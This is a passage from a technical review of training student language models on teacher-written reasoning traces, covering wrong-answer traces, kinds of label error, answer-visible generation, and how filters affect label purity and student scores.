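*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on students of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Training Gemma-2-2B on human-written solutions gave 17% on MATH-500, compared with 19% for wrong-answer traces and 23% for correct ones, both from a 27-billion-parameter teacher in the same family. On short Python problems, the figures were 22%, 26% and 29%. Wrong-answer traces can therefore also help much smaller students, including on tasks outside mathematics. But the gaps are small, and each figure is the best test score at any point in training, which inflates all of them.

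A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain mostly sound reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's wrong-answer traces and found only minor problems in six. To test the effect of bad reasoning, they asked the teacher for solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct traces. Gemma-2-2B scored 12% before training. After training, it scored 23% with no flawed traces, 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were.

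At the start of training, the student predicted the flawed traces almost as well as the correct ones. Its loss was 0.59 on the fully flawed set, 0.57 on the correct set and 0.86 on the human solutions. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) separates a trace's content from its accessibility, meaning how readily a particular student can learn from it, and argues that neither alone determines how well the trace works as training data. The flawed traces were accessible, but their content was false, and training on them made the student worse.

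Training on wrong answers instead of correct ones lowered scores most on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The three students Chandra and colleagues tested scored 34–38% after training on correct traces and 16–21% after training on wrong ones.

### Habits that reinforcement learning can use

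Gandhi and colleagues also used Countdown, but they followed the cold start with RL and found that wrong answers in the cold-start data did not reduce final performance. They first compared two models of about three billion parameters under identical RL. Both started equally low, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Qwen's traces already contained checks and backtracking before RL, while Llama's contained hardly any.

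To test whether this was the cause, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown traces that showed chosen behaviours, fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of them, and ran RL again. After a cold start on traces with backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen during RL. A set containing only traces with wrong answers worked equally well. Two control sets had the template but no reasoning, with the trace either left empty or replaced by filler of the same length. Llama stayed at about 30–35% after a cold start on either control set.

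Because of the controls, this is the clearest evidence that organisation can matter separately from the template. In the model that had seen all four behaviours, RL then increased two of the habits the labels had taught, backtracking and checking, and reduced the other two, goal-setting and working backwards.

The two Countdown experiments used different students, teachers and traces, so the reason for their conflicting results isn't certain, but the most likely reason is that only one of them used RL. In *Shape of Thought*, training ended with imitation, so the labels were the student's only source of skill at the game. For Gandhi and colleagues, the labels only had to get the student to search, because the reward then separated good searches from bad ones. Countdown also suits this approach unusually well, because it requires little knowledge beyond simple arithmetic.

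Cai and colleagues extended the test to eight kinds of puzzle, using traces from an RL-trained copy of the student instead of a stronger teacher. Wrong-answer traces changed the result after RL in the same direction as correct ones on every puzzle where they could compare the two, except one about self-referential statements. They then paired each good trace and its answer with a different problem. The traces still followed the template perfectly, but RL made almost no progress. The student had learned to write well-formed text unrelated to the question, and RL couldn't undo this.

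*Beyond Semantics* (2025), however, reports that models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct traces. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as thoughts, describes question-answering models that did better when trained on correct answers with incorrect traces than on correct answers with correct traces. Cai and colleagues' shuffled labels, by contrast, gave each problem a wrong answer as well as a wrong trace. When the training answers are correct, a student may learn to produce them regardless of what the traces contain. A sensible-looking trace would then be weak evidence of how the student reached its answer.

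More backtracking in the labels doesn't always help. Cai and colleagues used solvers and hand-written rules to produce traces with a set number of backtracks, fine-tuned models on them, and then applied RL. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B scored 38.9% with no backtracks in its labels, 69.7% with one and 32.4% with three. On Sudoku it scored 14.4% with none and 28.9% with five, but 0% with one or ten. Two other models did not collapse at one or ten, so those zeros probably reflect unstable training. On a simple pattern puzzle, all three models did best with no backtracks. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gave models equal compute at test time and found that training on backtracking beat training on direct solutions for Sudoku but did worse for Countdown. A developer who trains a student on a teacher's traces therefore also copies how much the teacher searches, which may not suit the task.

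### A cold start meant to teach a format

Magomere and colleagues use their cold start partly to teach output format. Their student, Llama-3.1-8B, splits a sentence into separate factual claims so that another model can check each one against retrieved evidence. For example, it should split "Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" into two claims. The cold start is meant to teach the student to tag its reasoning and its list of claims, along with the basics of splitting.

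The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote labels for about 15,700 sentences. Removing malformed outputs left 13,700 for training and 1,500 for testing. This filter only checks whether a label follows the template, so it doesn't catch labels that split the sentence badly.

The table shows the final fact-checking score (macro-F1, which weighs supported and unsupported claims equally) on biographies and on FELM, a set of world-knowledge answers.

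| Training of the 8-billion-parameter student | Biographies | FELM |
|---|---|---|
| None, instructions only | 67.46 | 68.57 |
| Cold start only | 71.55 | 66.39 |
| RL only | 72.71 | 64.94 |
| Cold start, then the same RL | 71.70 | 66.10 |
| Cold start, then RL with an added reward for claim quality | 73.15 | 67.23 |

With the same RL rewards, adding the cold start lowered the score on biographies by 1.0 point and raised it on FELM by 1.2. RL alone should have done much worse if the student had depended heavily on the teacher's labels to learn the template, so the reward for correct formatting was apparently enough to teach it.

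The cold start had a clearer effect on how finely the student split sentences. After RL alone, the student averaged 1.49 claims per input on biographies and 3.40 on FELM, because coarse claims suited the checking model. With a cold start before RL, it averaged 2.03 and 4.43. Format was a stated purpose of the cold start, but the effect that visibly lasted through RL was the habit of splitting sentences more finely. This was not a clear gain in skill, since the untrained student still had the best score on FELM.

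### Latent skill and missing knowledge

Teaching the template and some organisation can be enough when the student already has the knowledge but uses it unreliably. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) sorted the 2024 competition problems by difficulty and found that fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 traces in the style of DeepSeek-R1 enabled Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to progress from solving easy problems to solving medium ones. The mathematical topic of the traces made no difference, which suggests that the student was learning a way of working rather than new mathematics. That style was not enough for the hard problems, where adding more examples brought diminishing returns.

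A student can reach the right answer to a medical question and still lack the facts to justify it. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 for 10,178 medical exam questions. Its accuracy by majority vote over 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 84.1%. The share of its steps that contained a factual error also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%, according to a judging model told to ignore style. Two clinical experts labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and each found an increase of about 13 percentage points. The teacher's error rate was 17.3%.

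The student could already produce the correct answer to most of the questions on which it improved. The vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions, and on 123 of these the correct option had been the runner-up before training. It had been absent from all 64 attempts on only seven. Jiang and colleagues infer that the student learned to choose better among its own answers and to write like an expert, but lacked the knowledge to get each statement right. An evaluator who judged the student by its answers, or by how expert its text sounded, would have missed this problem.

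Learning to organise reasoning well in other subjects doesn't fill gaps in knowledge. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* gave the same medical fine-tuning to plain Qwen2.5-7B and to a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, mostly on maths and code. The plain model averaged 52.8% on five medical tests, and the distilled model averaged 38.1%. Their Information Gain was nearly equal, at 2.35 and 2.25, but the plain model had a Knowledge Index of 63.4, compared with 56.5 for the distilled model. The comparison is not entirely fair, because DeepSeek had started from a maths version of Qwen2.5, which may have known less medicine than the plain model.

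Labels can supply some of the knowledge a student lacks. The same fine-tuning raised the plain model's Knowledge Index from 49.7 to 63.4. Jiang and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B, a much weaker student, on their teacher's traces. Its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. A weaker student depends on the labels for facts as well as form, so factual errors in them are likely to harm it more than they would a stronger one.

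Before making any labels, a developer can sample the untrained student many times on each problem. If correct answers appear occasionally, a few hundred well-organised traces may be enough, even if some contain mistakes. If none do, the labels probably have to teach the missing content, and that content has to be correct. This test works poorly on multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing among four options will almost certainly pick the right one within 64 attempts. For those questions, the developer also has to check the reasoning steps.

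## What errors do the labels carry?

The student trains on every token of a label, but a verifier usually checks only the answer, so a label that passes can still contain a lot that the student should not learn. The table gives an invented example of each main kind of error, based on the apple problem, where 23 − 8 + 6 = 21.

| Kind of error | Example | Does a check of the answer catch it? |
|---|---|---|
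| Wrong answer | "23 − 8 = 16, and 16 + 6 = 22. Answer: 22" | Yes |
| Right answer by wrong reasoning | "23 − 8 = 16, and 16 + 6 = 21. Answer: 21" | No |
| Rationale fitted to a known answer | The teacher gets the answer in advance and writes "The result has to be 21, so the delivery must add to the stock" | No |
| Trace that does not reflect what produced the answer | The teacher remembers the problem and its answer, then writes out a correct subtraction and addition | No |
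| Malformed, truncated or repetitive text | The trace stops at "23 −", or repeats "15 + 6 = 21" for pages | Only if the tagged answer is missing |
| Text that the verifier never reads | A correct solution, followed by a page about gardening | No |

A false positive is a label with a wrong answer or wrong reasoning that the verifier accepts. Even a label without these errors may pass on traits of the teacher that no reader would find in the text.

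### Wrong answers and damaged text

Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter (2026) give a typical wrong answer in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts*. The question was how many ways there are to put five identical balls into two identical boxes. The model correctly evaluated a standard formula and answered 6, but that formula is for distinct boxes. The right answer is 3, because the only ways to split the balls are 5 and 0, 4 and 1, and 3 and 2.

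An answer check removes such a label if the reference answer is right. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI models. They judged 16 of the reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. When the reference answer is wrong, the check discards correct solutions and keeps any that reach the same wrong answer.

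Malformed text is easier to find. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter teacher to summarise and categorise 500 news articles in JSON, a machine-readable format. Six outputs were malformed, and Chaganti dropped them. Fewer than 1% of the category labels were outside the permitted lists, such as "humourous" for an article's framing, and these stayed in the training data.

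Truncation can be harder to notice. Ho and colleagues first limited the teacher's traces to 128 tokens, which was too short for many of their tasks. Because they asked for the final answer in a second prompt, a trace that broke off mid-argument could still be paired with the right answer and pass the filter. Students trained on these traces mostly kept their own reasoning under about 128 tokens too. A generous limit also has a drawback, because traces longer than about 500 tokens were typically repetitive or digressive.

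For code, the verifier may check only a small part of the label. In the experiments of Tiwari and colleagues, it extracted the Python program from a response and ran the tests, while SFT trained the student on the whole response. One task was to remove duplicates from a list without changing its order. One response that passed was 6,945 tokens long, with a correct program followed by unrelated code about permissions on Android phones. Another response from the same group solved the task in 114 tokens. If the developer averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, the first label has 61 times the weight of the second, and nearly all of that weight trains the student to keep writing after the program is finished.

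A third response contained a correct program and then the word "assistant", repeated up to the limit of 8,192 tokens. When Tiwari and colleagues picked one passing response at random for each of 3,252 coding tasks, 14 ran to that limit. These 14 labels are 0.4% of the set, but they contain as many tokens as about 1,100 labels of median length. The teacher wrote the responses during its own RL, some of them early on, so a fully trained teacher would probably produce fewer like these 14.

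### Right answers from wrong reasoning

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the false positives of a four-billion-parameter maths model. In some, the error doesn't affect the answer, as when the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5 but the question is about |x|. In others, the model uses an operation without checking that it is allowed, or an unsound method happens to give the right number. In one "miracle step", the model writes several confused lines and then the correct x = 1003, with nothing to connect them.

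A miracle step suggests that the value came from somewhere other than the written reasoning, perhaps from memory. A more fluent teacher that has memorized the answer to a published competition problem could still write a derivation in which every line is valid, which would hide the source of the answer. Yeadon and colleagues cite work from 2023 on how a written trace can differ from the computation behind an answer.

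For imitation, the gap may not matter, because a valid derivation is good training material wherever the answer came from. It becomes a problem when the trace leaves out whatever decided the answer. Suppose the teacher remembers which substitution solves an equation and writes "let u = x + 1/x" without giving a reason. The student can learn to write that line for that equation, but the label doesn't show how to find a substitution for the next one. Checking the steps would not reveal the omission, because all of them are correct.

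The share of correct answers that come with wrong reasoning depends heavily on the task. In 2022, Ho and colleagues read a GPT-3-era teacher's traces for multiple-choice questions about dates and found incorrect reasoning in 28% of the traces with correct answers. Discarding these flawed traces helped the student only when the training sets being compared had the same number of labels.

Multiple choice makes this problem worse because guesses often succeed. Suppose a teacher can solve half of a set of five-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 60% right, and one in six of those right answers is a guess. Retrying adds more correct guesses. Eight guesses at a five-option question include a right one 83% of the time, so a developer who samples until an answer passes will collect labels for most of the questions that the teacher doesn't understand.

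Yeadon and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions for this reason. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 of the physics questions in numbered steps. Physicists annotated about three quarters of the resulting 237 traces and two language models annotated all of them, then the lead author settled the disagreements. Of the 154 traces with a correct answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

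In 22 of the 24 traces, the answer did not depend on the error. Eight errors were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips in calculation or algebra that did not change the requested result. The other two traces, about 1% of those with correct answers, lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one, the question was whether the frequency of a certain vibration in a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is not why the frequency falls. In the other, the model had to count the values below 14 in a physics problem. It wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as identical, but the count was right because both are below 14.

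The relevant rate, 16% or 1%, depends on the purpose. An evaluator checking whether the models had a sound argument can mostly ignore false side remarks, but in SFT they are training targets like any other sentence.

The 16% figure is also uncertain. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a trace contained an error only 79% of the time, and the lead author decided 16 of the 24 cases. The reference answers were also available during annotation, which could make subtle errors in correct-looking traces easier to miss.

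*Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports how many defects a panel of language models found in reasoning traces for competition mathematics. Nemotron-3-super, an Nvidia model, solved 80% of the problems from the 2026 American competition. Traces with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while traces with wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. By the jury's count, then, at most 17% of the correct-answer traces had a fatal defect, and fewer if some had several. The models on the jury can flag sound steps and miss bad ones.

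The 17.3% error rate for Jiang and colleagues' medical teacher is per step rather than per trace, so it isn't comparable with these figures. But a long trace with that error rate probably contains at least one error. A developer who keeps only correct answers should still expect a substantial minority of the labels to contain something false, and should measure the rate on their own task rather than rely on one from physics.

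### Scattered mistakes and repeated ones

As with the randomised digits, wrong answers do more harm when the same ones repeat. Suppose a teacher gets one kind of problem wrong 60% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, each appears in only 3% of the labels, and a student that always gives its most probable answer can be right every time. If the teacher always makes the same mistake, such as subtracting deliveries instead of adding them, that student is wrong every time.

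At temperature 1.0, a student that matches the labels' frequencies is wrong 60% of the time in both cases. Scattered mistakes cancel only when something favours the most common answer, such as a low temperature or a majority vote over many attempts. They may also partly cancel during training, if the student learns the regular pattern more easily than the exceptions.

The classical theory of learning from noisy labels describes when this works. In the simplest case there are two classes, and chance flips each label with probability η, independently of the example and of the other labels. The correct class remains the more common one if η is below ½. If n labels bear on the same question, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

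probability that the majority is wrong ≤ exp(−n(1 − 2η)² / 2).

Bringing this limit down to about 1% takes 25 labels when η = 0.2 and 225 when η = 0.4. More classes help if the errors spread evenly over the wrong ones. With c classes, the correct one is then still the most common label as long as η is below 1 − 1/c, which is 90% for ten classes.

Teacher labels break the assumptions behind these results. The errors are not independent, because a single model writes all the labels and can repeat the same mistake throughout. If it does, 25 labels are hardly more useful than one. The error rate also varies between examples, since teachers fail more often on harder problems. On some kinds of problem, the same wrong answer may outnumber the right one. Filtering by answer adds another bias, because it removes the mistakes that lead to wrong answers and leaves those that tend to reach right answers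 on the training problems, such as a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

A problem also has no single correct label to vote for, because its solution can take countless forms and the student may see only one of them. Any averaging must happen across problems, over the rules and steps their solutions share.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

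The main measure was the probability the model gave to the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% when trained on random errors and 48.8% when trained on the consistent rule. Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall from 50% to the length of the texts. The gap was larger when the models had to write their single most probable solution to new problems. The model trained on random errors got 52.8% right, and the one trained on the consistent rule got 35.5%.

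Most of the protection therefore seems to come from random errors being spread across different wrong answers. The models' preference for truth itself was modest, and on this data Krestnikov found none in models with fewer than 86 million parameters. Even with four random errors to every correct solution, the correct one's share was 36.1%, compared with 20% for copying frequencies. But when four in five solutions followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

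Errors can vary from problem to problem and still follow a pattern. In larger models, of up to about three billion parameters, Krestnikov used a digit in the problem to determine which wrong number appeared, a pattern the models could learn. In the largest model, the correct solution's share fell to 43.7%, compared with 56.6% when the errors were random. Part of the drop may reflect lower confidence rather than a preference for the false answers, because in the one model Krestnikov checked, the correct solution still outweighed the specific wrong one. A teacher that misreads every problem containing the phrase "fewer than" would produce similarly predictable errors.

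These models knew nothing before training, whereas a real student has already learned arithmetic and may resist some false rules. In a real cold start, the student may also memorise the scattered errors. Krestnikov cites earlier findings that neural networks can memorise random labels (Zhang and colleagues, 2017) but also tolerate massive label noise (Rolnick and colleagues, 2017). These findings are compatible because a memorised random error mostly affects the problem it came with. A false rule, however, is something the student can apply to every similar problem.

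### Showing the teacher the answer

A sentence can be true in every label and still do harm when the student learns it. This can happen with answer-visible generation.

The argument for the method is that it produces labels for problems the teacher cannot solve alone, which ordinary filtering would discard. A teacher that can see the answer only has to explain how the evidence leads to it, which is often easier than finding it. An earlier method, STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), also has a model write rationales with the correct answer in view, for use in its own training.

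*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) showed the teacher the diagnosis in a task on which the teacher is very weak. Without seeing it, the teacher, an eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, correctly diagnosed 15.5% of the test cases. At that accuracy, one attempt at each of the 18,388 training cases would give about 2,850 labels that pass an answer check. With the diagnosis visible, the teacher wrote a trace for every training case.

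The difficulty is that the student will never see the answer in advance. Let a be the answer and q(y|x,a) the probability that the teacher writes label y for prompt x when it knows a. The student gets only x, so the perfect student's distribution is

p(y|x) = Σ P(a|x) q(y|x,a), summed over the possible answers a.

Here P(a|x) is the probability that the answer is a, given only the prompt. In effect, the student guesses an answer and then writes what the teacher would have written if told that guess was correct. This does little harm when the prompt makes the answer obvious, but otherwise the student states its guess as confidently as the teacher would state a known answer.

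One training case shows how this gets into a label. The patient is 18 and has had mild weakness of the face and palate since the age of 8, with leg muscles that tire during swimming. A blood test shows creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, at 249 units (the normal range is 30 to 150). The teacher is also given the diagnosis, nemaline myopathy, an inherited muscle disease, and is told not to use it explicitly until the end of its reasoning. It writes that these are classic signs of the disease and that the enzyme level fits. It then adds, "I think the ground truth is Nemaline myopathy", says that the symptoms agree, and gives the diagnosis inside its tags.

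Singh and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter student model. One learned from the teacher's original traces, and the other learned from traces in which a simple text filter had deleted every statement of the form "ground truth is". In the example, the filter removed only that sentence. Both students received only the patient's case as input during training and testing.

The unfiltered student wrote the phrase in 33.9% of 2,000 test cases, although nobody had given it a ground truth. It named the wrong disease in 89.1% of those traces, and when it did, it gave that disease as its diagnosis 74.5% of the time. The filtered student wrote the phrase in only three cases. The table divides the test cases by what the unfiltered student wrote.

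| Unfiltered student's trace | Cases | Unfiltered student's accuracy | Filtered student's accuracy | Teacher's accuracy, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "ground truth" phrase | 1,322 | 20.5% | 21.9% | 17.9% |
| Phrase with the right disease | 74 | 77.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Phrase with a wrong disease | 604 | 2.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| All cases | 2,000 | 17.2% | 19.6% | 15.5% |

The phrase did not cause all of the fall from 20.5% to 2.7%, which Singh and colleagues describe as a collapse of 18 percentage points. The filtered student, which almost never used the phrase, scored only 10.6% on the same 604 cases, so those cases were harder to begin with. Filtering gained about 48 correct diagnoses on them and 19 among the cases with no phrase, but lost about 20 among the 74 where the phrase named the right disease. The net gain of 47 accounts for the difference between 17.2% and 19.6%.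 This breakdown is only descriptive, because it sorts the cases by one student's successes and failures. The other student would look better on the failures and worse on the successes by chance alone.

The overall comparison is more reliable. The filtered student beat the unfiltered one by 2.4 points (p = 0.015) and its teacher by 4.0 points (p < 0.001). The unfiltered student's lead over the teacher could be due to chance (p = 0.129). However, each student comes from a single training run, so the tests don't account for variation between runs.

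Filtering also changed how the student reasoned. The unfiltered student used phrases such as "wait" or "actually" 0.83 times per response, compared with 0.15 for the filtered student and 0.28 for the teacher. Singh and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered student was inventing a ground truth and then arguing with it. Ranking the students by how often they used such phrases would again have put the worse one first.

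The study is good evidence that a teacher's privileged information can leak into a student's habits, but much weaker evidence that answer-visible labels are worth having. It includes no student trained on traces that the teacher wrote without seeing the diagnosis, so it cannot separate the benefit of seeing the answer from the benefit of training on thousands of cases. The filtered student's advantage over the teacher came from the diseases with the most training cases. It scored 29.8% to the teacher's 17.7% on the quarter of diseases with the most cases (a median of 59 each), but 13.3% to the teacher's 14.8% on the quarter with the fewest (a median of seven). A keyword search that copied the diagnosis of the most similar case got 39.4% of all test cases right, twice the filtered student's score, so much of the task may consist of recognising which words go with which disease.

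The text filter searched for one family of phrases, and Singh and colleagues point out that it misses other wordings, so 33.9% is a minimum. A text filter also can't detect hindsight that isn't expressed in any particular wording. For example, a teacher given the diagnosis can go straight to the one relevant symptom in a page of irrelevant ones, and the student then learns to imitate that reasoning without having the diagnosis to guide it.

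## Which filters remove the errors, and at what cost?

A filter selects which labels go into the training set. If it keeps a bad label, the student learns an error. Discarding a good label matters little on an easy problem, because the teacher can write another, but on a hard problem it may have been the only good one.

### What each filter checks

Answer matching compares the final answer with a trusted key and ignores the trace. Extracting the answer can itself introduce errors. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), from the OpenThoughts project, reports that the same student scored 55.0% on MATH-500 with one extraction program and 82.2% with another, presumably because the first program missed many correct answers. Used as a filter, the first program would have discarded many good labels.

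Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so they miss failures on any other input. If no tests exist, a model has to write them, and a wrong test rejects correct programs.

A majority vote can filter responses without an answer key. The developer samples the teacher several times on one problem and keeps the responses that share the most common answer. This works when the wrong answers vary, but fails when the teacher keeps giving the same one. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured both patterns in *Beyond Rejection Sampling* by sampling a seven-billion-parameter maths model many times per problem. Harder problems usually produced a wider range of wrong answers, which favours voting. But on some problems the model failed most of the time and nearly always gave the same wrong answer, so a vote would keep the wrong labels and discard the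 right ones.

A judging model takes a problem and its label as input and classifies the solution as correct or incorrect. Unlike answer matching, it can reject bad reasoning, but only if it detects the mistake. Guha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which is far better than GPT-4o-mini at competition mathematics. A judge that can't solve a problem may accept any solution that looks convincing.

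Giving the judge a reference solution makes its task easier, because comparing two arguments takes less skill than finding one. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for olympiad problems, many of which ask for a proof and so have no final answer to match. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the reference into steps and marks each step as correct, incorrect or missing in the teacher's solution. It accepts a label only if it approves the written solution in several separate readings. It doesn't see the trace during these readings, so the trace can't affect its verdict on the proof, and a flawed trace can pass if the proof after it is sound. The judge may also mark steps as missing in a valid proof that takes a different route from the reference.

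Step-level scoring wrongly rejects long labels more often than short ones. Suppose a judge wrongly faults 2% of sound steps, and the filter rejects any label with a faulted step. A flawless 10-step label then passes 82% of the time, and a flawless 50-step one only 36%.

Format rules catch missing tags, mixed languages, repeated passages and excessive length. They take almost no compute to run, but they don't check content, so a correctly formatted "Answer: 22" passes even when 22 is wrong.

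Human reviewers can check everything visible in a label, but they are slow. Ho and colleagues read 170 traces that had already passed an answer check and kept 123. Reviewers also miss errors, and they can't remove a trait that leaves no visible sign in the text.

Some tasks have neither an answer key nor a reference solution. The image-generation project *Look Back to Move Forward* kept an edit only if it improved the image. This filter checks each edit by its effect, but it needs a reliable way to score images and doesn't test the teacher's stated reason for the edit. Research that uses video is harder to check. If a teacher searches recordings, takes notes and writes a conclusion, a judging model could review the whole run and reject it if the notes don't support the conclusion. But the judge can't tell whether the notes are accurate unless it also watches the recordings.

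### How pure are the labels that pass?

Purity is the share of accepted labels that are good. Let π be the share of the teacher's labels that are good before filtering, s the share of good labels that the filter accepts, and f the share of bad labels that it accepts. Then

purity = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

The table applies this formula to a filter that accepts 95% of good labels and 10% of bad ones.

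| Teacher's labels that are good | Labels the filter accepts | Accepted labels that are good | Rejected labels that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91% | 99.4% | 51% |
| 70% | 70% | 95.7% | 11% |
| 20% | 27% | 70.4% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 14% | 33.3% | 0.3% |

The filter is equally accurate in every row, but its output gets much worse as the problems get harder. It multiplies the odds that a label is good by s/f, which is 9.5 here. When the teacher is right 20% of the time, the odds are 1 to 4 before filtering and 9.5 to 4 after. To reach 95.7% purity on these problems, a filter could accept only about 1% of bad labels. Real filters may do worse than the table suggests, because a judging model probably accepts more bad labels when the problem is hard for it too.

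Sampling the teacher until a label passes the filter replaces the rejected labels, but some of the accepted ones are still bad. If the teacher solves a problem 20% of the time, getting an accepted label takes 3.7 attempts on average, and 30% of accepted labels are bad. If the teacher can't solve the problem at all, every accepted label is bad, and the chance of accepting at least one in 20 attempts is 88%.

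A second filter with the same accuracy would raise purity from 70.4% to 95.8% if the two filters make unrelated mistakes. But two language models used as judges may well accept the same convincing errors.

Purity also depends on what counts as a good label. If a good label is one with the right final answer, answer matching with a reliable key accepts almost no bad labels. If a good label is one with sound reasoning, f is the chance that unsound reasoning reaches the right answer, which can be high for multiple-choice questions.

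### Does removing wrong labels help the student?

Several experiments have found that purer labels did not produce a better student, contrary to expectation. Many of these experiments compare label sets of different sizes, which makes it hard to separate the effects of purity from those of having fewer labels.

Guha and colleagues ran the largest test. For each subject, they generated 63,200 labels with DeepSeek-R1, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 labels from those that passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set. Each column below gives the student's average score on tests in the same subject as its training labels.

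| Labels used | Maths (%) | Code (%) | Science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63,200 | 65.6 | 27.4 | 51.9 |
| Random half | 64.8 | 25.1 | 48.8 |
| Judged correct by GPT-4o-mini | 61.4 | 25.5 | 46.4 |
| Majority answer among 16 | 62.3 | 26.6 | 47.1 |
| Eight longest of 16 | 63.9 | 26.9 | 48.8 |
| Eight shortest of 16 | 63.7 | 26.5 | 47.5 |
| No paragraph over 750 words | 64.5 | 19.6 | 45.7 |

They decided not to filter, because no filter clearly beat using every label. Comparing against the full set makes sense for a developer who has already paid for all 63,200 labels. But the full set was twice as large as the others, so its size could have offset any harm from the errors. The random half is the fair baseline for measuring that harm. No filter beat it in maths or science, but most did in code. There, the majority vote gained 1.5 points, while the judge's gain of 0.4 is within the margin of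 error.

The worst result in the table comes from a layout filter that removed code labels with long paragraphs. The student scored 5.5 points lower with this filter than with a random half of the labels, so even a filter that seems harmless needs testing.

These results apply only to the filters tested and don't show that a perfect filter would be useless. GPT-4o-mini may have rejected sound solutions that it couldn't verify.

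Guha and colleagues trained students on verified and unverified versions of an earlier OpenThoughts dataset. Verification lowered the average score of a seven-billion-parameter student from 45.0% to 41.9%, but raised that of a 32-billion-parameter student from 62.1% to 64.5%. This is surprising, because one would expect the smaller student to depend more on correct labels. Since verification only removes labels, the unverified set was probably larger, and the smaller student may have needed the extra examples more than it needed clean ones.

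The next table covers four more studies. One of them, *Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), aimed to shorten a model's reasoning.

| Stricter filter | Test | Score with the looser set (number of labels) | Score with the stricter set (number of labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini | Recent coding problems | 38.5% (16,000) | 36.0% (16,000) |
| Correct answers only, in *Hint Tuning* | 2025 competition problems | 50.0% (1,000) | 43.3% (421) |
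| Human review after an answer check | Date questions | 60.4% (170) | 55.0% (123) |
| Human review after an answer check, equal numbers | Date questions | 50.5% (123) | 55.0% (123) |
| Correct solutions only, olympiad problems | 2024–2026 competition problems | 60.6% (2,500) | 59.9% (768) |

Guha and colleagues compared a training set filtered by unit tests with an unfiltered set of the same size. The model trained on the filtered set did slightly worse on all three coding benchmarks. The filter tested only the labels that contained Python and kept all the others.

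The *Hint Tuning* result is weaker evidence than it looks. The correct-only set was less than half the size of the full one, and the scores on the 2025 problems were 15 solved against 13. On another competition, the scores were 53.3% and 33.3%, a gap of six problems out of 30. But the ablation's baseline scores suggest that its student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the main results, which average 16 attempts per problem, that model scored only 32.7% on the same competition with the full method. If it was the student in the ablation, most of the 20-point gap could be luck.

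The study is also a poor guide to labels from a stronger teacher. The traces came from the model itself, and Fan and colleagues cut many of them to the shortest opening that let a non-reasoning model reach the answer. Before this training, the model scored 73.3% on the 2025 problems, well above its score after training on either set.

Ho and colleagues tested the effects of label purity and quantity separately. Human-checked labels did better than an equal number of unchecked ones. The full set of 170 did better still, although 47 of its labels contained faulty or misleading reasoning. The test had only 111 questions, so each of these gaps is five or six questions. A student with 1.3 billion parameters showed the same ranking with larger gaps, scoring 38.7% with the full set, 28.8% with the human-checked labels and 18.9% with the smaller unchecked set. The smallest student did no better than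 guessing with any of the sets.

In the last row, from Mahdavi and colleagues, fewer than a third of the teacher's traces led to a correct solution, yet training on those alone did about as well as training on all of them. The benefit of removing errors seems to have offset the loss of more than two thirds of the data. The student trained only on correct traces also produced 29 near-complete proofs (6 or 7 points out of 7) in 1,440 attempts, compared with 20 for the student trained on all traces.

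These results suggest that a bad label is less useful than a good one but can still be better than no label. A developer who can't replace discarded labels should therefore compare the filtered set with the full one before choosing.

### Easy problems and short traces

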